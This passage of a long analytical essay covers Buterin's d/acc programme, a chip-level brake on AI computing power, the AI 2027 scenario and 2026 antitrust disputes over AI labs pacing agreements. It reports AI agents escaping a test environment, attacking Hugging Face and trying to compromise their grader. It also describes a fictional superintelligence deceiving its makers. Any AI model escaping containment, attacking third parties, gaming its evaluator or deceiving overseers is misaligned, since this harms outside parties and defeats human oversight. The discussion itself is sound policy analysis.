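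He also ran nine polls, putting three versions of a question to his followers on three platforms. Each asked whether they would rather see one body monopolize very advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see everyone wait ten years. The body was a company, a government or a multinational organisation, depending on the version. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. Buterin acknowledged that the polls were small. The respondents followed a blockchain designer, so they probably distrusted central authority more than most people do. The question also let them assume that a ten-year delay was possible. The polls are weak evidence about the public, but they show that licensing a few trusted developers would meet resistance from people who might accept a ban on everyone.

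One group proposed keeping AI under control by having a multinational consortium build the first superintelligence. Buterin thought such a body would naturally become a minimal world government, close to what Bostrom called a singleton. Another group wanted "polytheistic AI", with so many companies and people building AI systems that none could dominate. Buterin had more sympathy with this idea but doubted that it would last. Ethereum developers had spent years trying to stop any single program from running most of the network. Cutting the share of the leading one, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45% took deliberate effort by people who shared a goal. He feared that if the strongest AI could improve itself, it might pull ahead so fast that nobody could restore the balance.

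### How defence changes the game

Buterin's alternative was to make attacks less rewarding, so that there would be less need for anyone to forbid them. The prisoner's dilemma can represent two neighbouring countries, each of which can attack the other or keep the peace. The table gives one country's payoffs under three levels of defence. The neighbour faces the same choices.

| Defences | This country's choice | If the neighbour keeps the peace | If the neighbour attacks |
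|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Attacking is unprofitable | Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attacking is unprofitable | Attack | 2 | 1 |
| Victims are safe too | Keep the peace | 3 | 2 |
| Victims are safe too | Attack | 2 | 1 |

With weak defences, attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and only a contract or an enforcer can keep the peace. In the middle case the game becomes a stag hunt, in which keeping the peace is better as long as the country puts the chance of an attack below one half, so reassurance is enough. When victims are safe as well, keeping the peace is better whatever the neighbour does, and neither country needs to trust the other.

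Defence can do the same for Alexander's lake. Suppose a device cleans the water as it enters a farm and costs 400 dollars a month. Once more than 400 farms pollute, every owner without one gains by buying it. Each owner then ends up with 600 dollars a month, with no need for a pact or fines. That is 100 dollars less than under a working pact, and the lake stays polluted for swimmers.

Defence helps most against a plague that one person can release on everyone, the danger that Artir's overlapping local institutions handled badly. If a thousand laboratories each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of releasing a deadly virus, the chance of at least one release in a given year would be 63%. An inspectorate would have to make every laboratory a hundred times safer to reduce that to 1%. Air filters, tests and vaccines that stopped ninety-nine outbreaks in a hundred would achieve the same,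 without anyone needing to know which laboratory was careless.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, imagined such an outbreak in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus, and 60% of people wear masks when the devices warn them and stay at home when they are infected. The epidemic dies out, although the disease could have been five times as severe as Covid. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filtration halves that to 1.5. If the careful 60% then infect three fifths fewer people, the average falls to 0.96, and an epidemic shrinks when the average is below one. The epidemic ends even if four people in ten ignore the advice, whereas a single refusal would have voided Artir's contract between the fish farmers.

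Buterin also claimed that defence is good for democracy. Switzerland leaves most power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he attributed its survival partly to its mountains. He made the same case for the stateless peoples of the Zomia highlands in South-East Asia, whom the anthropologist James C. Scott studied. He contrasted both with the Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy. He selected these few cases, and other mountainous countries, such as Afghanistan, have had very harsh governments. Medieval castles were good defensive technology, but they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from their kings. In 2025, Buterin himself named feudal lords and castles as the model to avoid. Defence therefore has to be cheap enough for ordinary people to own, or it just gives power to local rulers.

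An experiment at Gitcoin had made Buterin doubt that a community could manage the alternative, which is to agree on who is doing harm and punish them. In the platform's fourth funding round, some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers, whom part of the community regarded as a nuisance. Quadratic funding lets people reward what they like but gives them no way to object, and Buterin noted that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which donors could pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated it. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to bad things together than to good ones, and that defensive tools can sometimes remove the need to agree. If people can block an abusive account themselves, for example, they have less reason to fight over censorship.

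The line between defence and attack is not always clear. A missile shield protects a city, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Buterin accepted that some technologies would be hard to classify, but he thought this did not invalidate his principle, just as hard cases do not invalidate the idea of freedom.

### A brake on AI hardware

People who work on AI safety raised the most serious objections to the 2023 essay. They told Buterin that his programme would be fine if the world had fifty years, but that machines might match people in three years and far surpass them in another three. On that timeline, building good things faster would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow the development of dangerous ones. In his 2025 essay, Buterin took up this objection and asked which restrictions he would support if time were that short.

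Buterin distrusted most of the available proposals to regulate AI. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers who spent more than $100 million training a model. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for far less, about $6 million by the figure Buterin quoted. He also expected every government to exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them, and he thought armed forces were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

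His first choice was legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI and the companies that provide it to them. More unusually, he also proposed liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do serious damage. This would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a reason to secure their machines, whoever attacked them.

If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

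1. Manufacturers would put a trusted component in every industrial AI chip, the kind that fills data centres. Consumer devices would not have one.
2. The chip would keep running only if it received new authorization every week.
3. The authorization would consist of digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. All three would have to sign.
4. The signatures would not refer to any particular machine, so the same three would unlock every chip in the world.
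5. If one body withheld its signature, all the chips would stop.

Buterin called the weekly signature scheme all-or-nothing, because nobody could keep one data centre running without keeping the others running too. Inspectors could check chips at random, and the nuisance of fetching signatures every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

The fourth step prevents a group from coordinating against everyone else. The 501 fish farmers could make the other 499 pay for all the filters because a fine applies to a particular person. A government that regulates AI by law can likewise issue a waiver to its own army. Under the weekly signatures, any group that wants to halt its rivals has to halt itself too. The third step also changes the majority game by requiring all three signatures. Two bodies can't agree to keep the chips running and continue racing over the third's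 objections, so nobody gains by breaking away to form a new majority.

The connection between the brake and partial coordination is an inference from how the brake works. Buterin did not say he designed it to fix partial coordination, and neither d/acc essay names *On Collusion* or *Coordination, Good and Bad*. He does acknowledge other influences. In 2023 he told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of their idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on democracy, and in 2025 he described it as an extension of cryptocurrency's values to other technologies.

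If AI developers' computing power quadruples every year, a 90% cut sets them back about twenty months, and a 99% cut about forty. Buterin thought a year of work in an emergency could be worth a hundred years of ordinary, complacent work. He also called the brake a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years.

Requiring every signature has drawbacks. If each body had one chance in a thousand of failing to sign in any given week because of a fault, a strike or a hacker, the world's AI chips would have about one chance in seven of stopping by accident each year. The designers could allow a short grace period to reduce this risk. A body could also refuse to sign until somebody paid it, like the stubborn fish farmer. Together the bodies would hold great power, though it would be narrower than the Gardener's, because they could stop everyone's machines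 but could not use them or decide what anyone built.

Cheating is a harder problem. If a state secretly owned 2% of the world's computing power in chips without the component, and a pause switched off 95% of the total, that state would hold two fifths of the remainder. A pause that nearly everyone obeyed could therefore give a lead to the one government that cheated. Researchers at Oxford concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could probably verify compliance with many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require large investments in new equipment. Because an attacker who can open a chip may defeat a single lock, one design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip, and every block checks for authorization separately.

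Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported an exchange in which a critic told Buterin that the pause was naive because no country would enforce it by military force. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it does not explain how the first chips would get their locks. It helps that a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips. But before they were frightened enough to want it, the governments that supervise those companies would still have to agree to a device that could switch off their own data centres.

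### Defence against a superintelligence

The environmental successes Buterin cites all came after the damage. London's worst smog killed thousands of people in 1952, and the air improved over the following decades. Buterin wrote that version N of a technology may cause a problem and version N+1 may fix it. The fix is possible only if someone survives version N, and some readers replied that the environmental record is no comfort if the first mistake with a superintelligence is also the last.

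The strength of this objection depends partly on how much a machine gains from extra computing power. If returns diminish sharply, a system with a hundred times the computing power is only somewhat more capable, and defenders who control most of the world's computers can outweigh it with many slightly weaker systems. If returns are steady or increasing, or if a new method gives one system a sudden jump, having more systems may not help the defenders. Nobody knows which case will apply to machines much more capable than any that exist.

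Another critic doubted that AI would favour defence, at least in persuasion. A programmer can train a system to manipulate people by rewarding it whenever it gets the intended response, which is easy to measure. Training a system to protect people is harder, because someone first has to decide which arguments are manipulative and which are good. The critic also thought that AI would weaken decentralization, because thousands of copies of one system could run a large company without the quarrels and misunderstandings that now limit a company's size.

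Buterin gave his fullest answer in *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025. *AI 2027*, released that April, is a scenario that Alexander helped write with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and three others. It has two endings. In one, the United States and China race, and in 2030 a superintelligence that has deceived its makers kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, American developers slow down and make their system safe, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling it. The endings resemble Buterin's two dangers, though *AI 2027* presents the second as much better.

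For the sake of argument, he accepted that progress might be as fast as they predicted, but objected that only one side seemed to benefit from it. In the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, yet medicine is expected to cure most diseases within a few years. He argued that a world with that much biological skill could also filter its air, detect new viruses at once and respond to them quickly. He thought that computer security would favour defenders in the long run, because software can become almost free of exploitable bugs, and that people could counter AI persuasion with AI assistants that worked for them.

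Buterin's criticism of the scenario is good, but it has a gap. A cure for cancer can spread over several years, but a defence against a surprise attack has to be in place in nearly every city when the attack comes. The attacking AI might also be designing the filters. Buterin's argument works best if many independent groups have capable systems and several years to use them, which is why he still favoured slowing down. If he is right that defence can hold, the case for rushing one friendly developer to supremacy is weaker, because the outcome would no longer depend on who came first.

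### The race as a reason to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then press China into an agreement limiting its AI. Buterin thought this risked combining the faults of a multipolar race with those of central control. During the race, both sides would have reason to skimp on safety, as the teams do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Afterward, the winner would write rules for people who had no say in them. Buterin preferred limits that applied equally to everyone and were carried out through real cooperation.

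In February 2026 Buterin objected to the idea of a race more generally. Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, had suggested that he work on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Buterin replied on the social network X that the phrase was mistaken because it didn't specify a direction. It implied that somebody else would do the same work two months later anyway, so that the only thing at stake was who won. He compared it to describing Ethereum as "working in finance".

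Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about Alexander's readers in 2019. The belief that somebody else will build a dangerous system anyway can cause a race to build it. If every laboratory is certain that its rivals will build one within two months, each sees little harm in building it first. But one laboratory's change of attitude would not slow the others, and Buterin's point is strongest for people who can build something different from what their rivals would have built.

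Buterin's essay *Balance of Power*, published on 30 December 2025, extended the argument from AI to institutions in general. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* lists the three centres of power he discussed: the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society. He thought people value the progress each brings but fear what each might do if it became too strong. According to U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* (2025), he believed the checks that used to restrain them no longer work.

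Buterin blamed economies of scale, the advantages that come with size. If one company has twice the resources of another and grows by 12% a year while the smaller one grows by 10%, it will have nearly five times the resources after fifty years and twelve times after a hundred. In the past, large organisations wasted a lot of effort on internal quarrels, and employees who left took ideas elsewhere. Automation reduces that waste, and products that customers can use but cannot inspect or alter reduce the spread of ideas. According to a summary of the essay by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he concluded that people now have to spread power deliberately.

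One of his methods was adversarial interoperability, making tools that work with a company's product without the company's permission. Examples include ad blockers and alternative apps for reading a social network. Such tools let users keep their contacts on the network while escaping the owner's control over what they see. Forks and ragequit offered a similar way out, but both required people to leave.

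He was also troubled by powerful groups joining forces. In 2013 some technology executives had talked of escaping from government, and by 2025 several were working closely with it. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes his objection to "two extremely powerful factions who should be balancing each other instead merging together". This closely resembles his worry in the 2019 and 2020 essays about sellers who stop competing, with citizens in the place of customers, though the resemblance is again an inference.

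Spreading power brings back the first danger, because it gives more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Buterin acknowledged this and offered d/acc as the complement, since better defences make it safer for many people to hold powerful tools. His two programmes depend on each other. If defence fails, his case for decentralization becomes much weaker, and a supporter of the Gardener would have a fair reply to it.

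By May 2026, Buterin was calling the tools he wanted "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. He discussed them in an interview for Andreessen Horowitz, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

### Slower data centres

In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports Buterin's worry that such limits could hurt smaller, decentralized data centres. He thought it more important to build emergency controls that could cut computing power sharply if the danger rose, according to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025). Like the brake described earlier, these controls would restrict developers little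 until somebody used them.

Eleven months later, Buterin defended the movement opposing data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and a "yes" on 28 of them would limit building. Buterin published his post five days later, and Frances (2026) reported it for the cryptocurrency news site Coinspeaker. He made a three-part case without using what he called "controversial 'doomer arguments'".

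- Better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two, so the delay would be short.
- The world needs the extra time to strengthen its defences against computer attacks and biological threats.
- Science depends on many things besides AI, so a year's delay to AI would delay science by much less than a year.

The first point holds under some growth rates. If better algorithms triple what a given computer can do each year, today's data centres will need at most two extra years to match what new ones with up to nine times the computing power would have done. However, researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, so a slower build-out might slow that progress too. And if algorithms do advance that fast on existing machines, the world gains only a little of the time that the second point requires.

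Frances thought the new post fitted what Buterin had argued since 2023, and its purpose does. A local ban works differently from the brake, though. It applies in one county, and a company can build in the next one or abroad, so it lacks the all-or-nothing feature that Buterin had thought so important. It also favours companies that already have data centres, because a shortage raises the price of what they own, much as a cartel gains by producing less. But the bans required no world authority or agreement among the laboratories. Voters acted county by county, often for reasons such as electricity prices, and their measures could still slow the race.

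The votes may not be the main cause of any slowdown. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that investors were already losing confidence. Three weeks before the election, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If companies are building more than they can profitably use, the profit motive will restrain them for a while, but it will also encourage them to build again when demand recovers.

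### Incentives, and who pays for defence

Buterin wanted developers to choose protective work because they believed in it. He thought the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. The d/acc message, to build profitable things but choose them carefully, might attract more developers. But by Alexander's argument, people who are careful lose to competitors who are not. A company that builds only defensive tools gives up the rest of the market, and if the rest is more profitable, its rivals will outgrow it.

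Buterin's experience with Ethereum gives him a partial answer, since social pressure did reduce Prysm's share. But those users lost little by switching to another program, and they all wanted the network to survive, while AI companies compete for far larger sums. Some investors have tried to make defensive technology profitable. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin about the essay on its podcast, directed listeners to def/acc, a programme for people who want to start companies in this field. The commercial approach suits defences that protect the buyer, such as antivirus software and air filters, because customers will pay for them.

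Liability is Buterin's stronger remedy because it changes the payoffs. Suppose a company saves 2 million dollars by leaving out a safeguard, which raises the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a hundred. The expected damage is 10 million dollars, so a company that had to pay for it would keep the safeguard. But a company worth 100 million dollars can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 1 million and it comes out ahead by taking the risk. Buterin recognised that many users of AI could never pay for a catastrophe. He answered that their suppliers also had larger customers who could pay and would demand safe products, but no company could pay for the worst disasters he feared.

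Other defences, such as open-source vaccines, are public goods, so Buterin's programme for escaping coordination problems has to solve one of the oldest of them, how to fund public goods. A company can recover its costs by keeping a vaccine's recipe secret, but this gives the public less reason to trust the vaccine. Buterin observed in 2025 that most of the leading projects in d/acc's fields were proprietary, and that this encouraged talk of winning an industry when the aim should have been to protect people in time.

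Buterin put his hopes in better funding methods, the newest of which was "deep funding". Quadratic funding had become a popularity contest that favoured projects users could see over the software those projects relied on. Deep funding asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third, and by how much. He had in mind a well-known study in which people offered about 80 dollars to save birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 were at risk, which suggests that people are bad at judging large totals.

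For example, a fund might have 900 dollars to split between two programs that Ethereum relies on. If jurors judge that one contributed twice as much as the other, the programs get 600 and 300 dollars. If they then judge that a third of the first program's value came from a library written by somebody else, 200 of the 600 dollars goes to the library's little-known author. There are far too many such questions for people to answer, so anyone may submit an AI model that answers all of them. Jurors answer a small random sample, and the fund combines the models whose answers best match theirs. Buterin hoped that this would leave less room for corruption, since each juror decides only a little. A briber who could guess the sample, or corrupt a large part of the jury, would still influence which models the fund chose.

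This method allocates money but does not raise it, so, like quadratic funding, it does not solve the donors' free-rider problem. Balvi, the fund through which Buterin has supported open-source vaccines, air filters and cheap tests, began with a windfall. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him much of its supply without his asking, and its price soared in 2021.

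## Agreements among AI developers: safety measure or cartel, 2018–2026

Buterin wanted better defences so that people would have less to agree on. Other writers wanted AI developers to agree to slow down, and in 2026 several developers began to say the same. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched teams double their expected payoffs if both take full precautions, so an agreement between them would solve the problem. A similar agreement between two sellers is a cartel. A pact among AI laboratories can be both a safety measure and a cartel, and whether the public gains from it depends on how dangerous the race is.

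Suppose two laboratories have van Damme's payoffs, so that each gets 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both hurry. If both hurry, the public gets products worth 6, compared with 2 under a pact to go slowly, but hurrying may also cause a disaster that does the public 100 units of harm.

| | Each laboratory | Public, if hurrying is safe | Public, if hurrying has a 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
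| Both hurry | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Both go slowly | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The public gains from the pact if the chance of disaster is above 4% and loses otherwise. The laboratories gain either way, so their support for a pact is not evidence that the race is dangerous. Outsiders have to learn the risk some other way, often from the laboratories' own tests.

### Early proposals

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A company that kept this promise would behave like a team with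 no enmity in the race model, and the leader could take every precaution without fear of being overtaken by that company. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the other project was careful enough, and no other company had promised anything in return. Customers would also lose the benefit of competition between the two suppliers.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI, treated the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. They thought developers were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, gained a lot from joint caution, lost little when a rival cheated, gained little by cheating, and lost a lot if everyone cheated. Each condition except trust changes how much a player gains or loses in the prisoner's dilemma, as better defences do for the two neighbouring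 countries.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield look for conflicts between competition law and proposals of this kind, including a promise to assist a rival. Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that improve production or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition survives. Laboratories that shared safety research would have a good chance of qualifying for the exemption. A pact to delay new models would have more trouble showing that the delay was indispensable, because each company could take precautions by itself. Its defenders would answer that a company that did so would fall behind rivals that hurried. Felstead uses the race model to make this legal argument, citing Armstrong and colleagues on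 enmity between teams.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks the choice of test would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement, and that a court could well see an agreement to improve products more slowly as an agreement to restrict output.

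American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that nobody could defend a restraint of trade by claiming that competition itself does harm. In 1990 it ruled against court-appointed lawyers who had jointly refused new cases until their pay rose, although they said better pay would mean a better defence for the poor.

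Lawyers disagreed about how this applied to AI. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that the laboratories' own statements had put them in a difficult position, and that they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that preventing a catastrophe raises output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that serve a larger, lawful collaboration.

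Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the same division, worried about the opposite kind of agreement, in which companies jointly decline to add safety measures. In a European precedent, a group of carmakers worked together on cleaning up exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required, which prevented competition that would have made the cars cleaner. In 2021 the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, though Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid nothing.

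Companies can collaborate in many ways with little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats reports of incidents, vulnerabilities and malicious uses as less risky subjects for collaboration than release dates, training spending and the pace of innovation. Each company remains free to slow its own work, but doing so alone puts it at a disadvantage in a race. A joint agreement to slow down would remove that disadvantage, but it is legally risky.

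### From a lone pledge to a joint appeal

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its position resembled that of the last owner still running a filter in Alexander's lake example.

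In July, employees of many laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, though they had the power only to ask for a slower pace. The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

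Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), along with AI's growing part in building its own successors. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

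1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them.

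Amodei called some forms of the second step "legally challenging", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, and Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that OpenAI later announced it was admitting evaluators in some form. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, records one prominent dissenter, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company sells chips to most of the competitors.

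Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan either. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to make their models safe, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. Alexander had described this market restraint in 2014 and thought it real but fragile. It works best when the buyer is the person at risk, but the July attack hit a company that had not bought the model.

### The request for a waiver

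Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that their lawyers had no leaked documents and relied on what executives had said, calling the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

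The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, because American courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely for acting alike. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs most, but if the companies spent those weeks comparing security flaws, they were probably within the law. In November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether there was an agreement.

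Antitrust officials from both parties saw no need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought genuine safety work was already legal. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

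Three kinds of protection, of differing strength, were under discussion. Only Congress can create an exemption, which would stop lawsuits as well as prosecutions. A safe harbour protects conduct that meets set conditions. Guidance describes what the agencies intend to prosecute, and courts may find it persuasive, but it would not stop consumers from suing. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the think tank ITIF had asked in May for a safe harbour for companies that share old, anonymous and aggregated information. This would do little for a pacing agreement, whose members need to know what each named rival is training now. An embedded evaluator might solve that problem by inspecting each company and telling the others only whether that company had complied.

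*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had spoken of a narrow one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have granted any exemption by early December.

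Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic was raising its rivals' costs by accepting a burden and then asking governments to impose it on everyone. This criticism does not depend on the companies having colluded. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for a billion dollars over five years. That is 200 million dollars a year, which would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in 50 billion but half of revenue for one that takes in 400 million. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by paying evaluators out of public funds. Public funding would also stop companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors.

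### Who could punish a breach

The media scholar David Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked why anyone should trust the industry to police itself when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in his newsletter that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its findings but cannot fine anyone.

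The White House adopted a weaker arrangement on 29 September, a voluntary accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised internal controls and outside audits. Townhall, in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), welcomed it as a defeat for the slowdown, which in its view would have frozen competition in favour of the two leading companies. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so it raises little antitrust difficulty and does little to slow the race.

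| Arrangement | Inside | Outside | Who could punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, 2018 | OpenAI | Other developers and customers | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic | Its rivals | Nobody; Anthropic could change the pledge |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Employees who signed | Their employers | The signatories, by speaking out or resigning |
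| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Companies that admit no evaluators | Evaluators can report a breach but not penalise it |
| Joint limits on pace, proposed in September 2026 | Leading developers in democracies | Customers, smaller firms, Chinese developers | Members, by speeding up again |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Other developers and the public | No court; only public or political pressure |

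Courts would not enforce an agreement among AI developers on joint limits, and might punish the members for keeping it. Price-fixing cartels have the same weakness, but a developer that secretly broke the limits might be months ahead before the others noticed.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei turned to legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. His most specific proposal was to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Today's AI cannot build its successor without human help, but he thought it might soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

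A statute avoids two problems of a private pact, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and the law would bind those that did not want to cooperate. It would cover all American developers but not foreign ones, and an agency could punish a breach by stopping training or release. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and none about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His objection concerns a smaller-scale version of the tyranny in Alexander's trade-off.

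Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January, held back general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment. These steps are better evidence of sincerity than a request for an exemption, because Anthropic gives something up whatever its rivals do. Its rivals did not visibly match these steps. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Mowshowitz's newsletter that week described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

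Amodei believes that good examples spread through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up two months of a lead. Amodei admitted that his method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was therefore running two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade if the best practices are still far from adequate.

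The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long the measures would delay advances in AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects the 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect of the training delay. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

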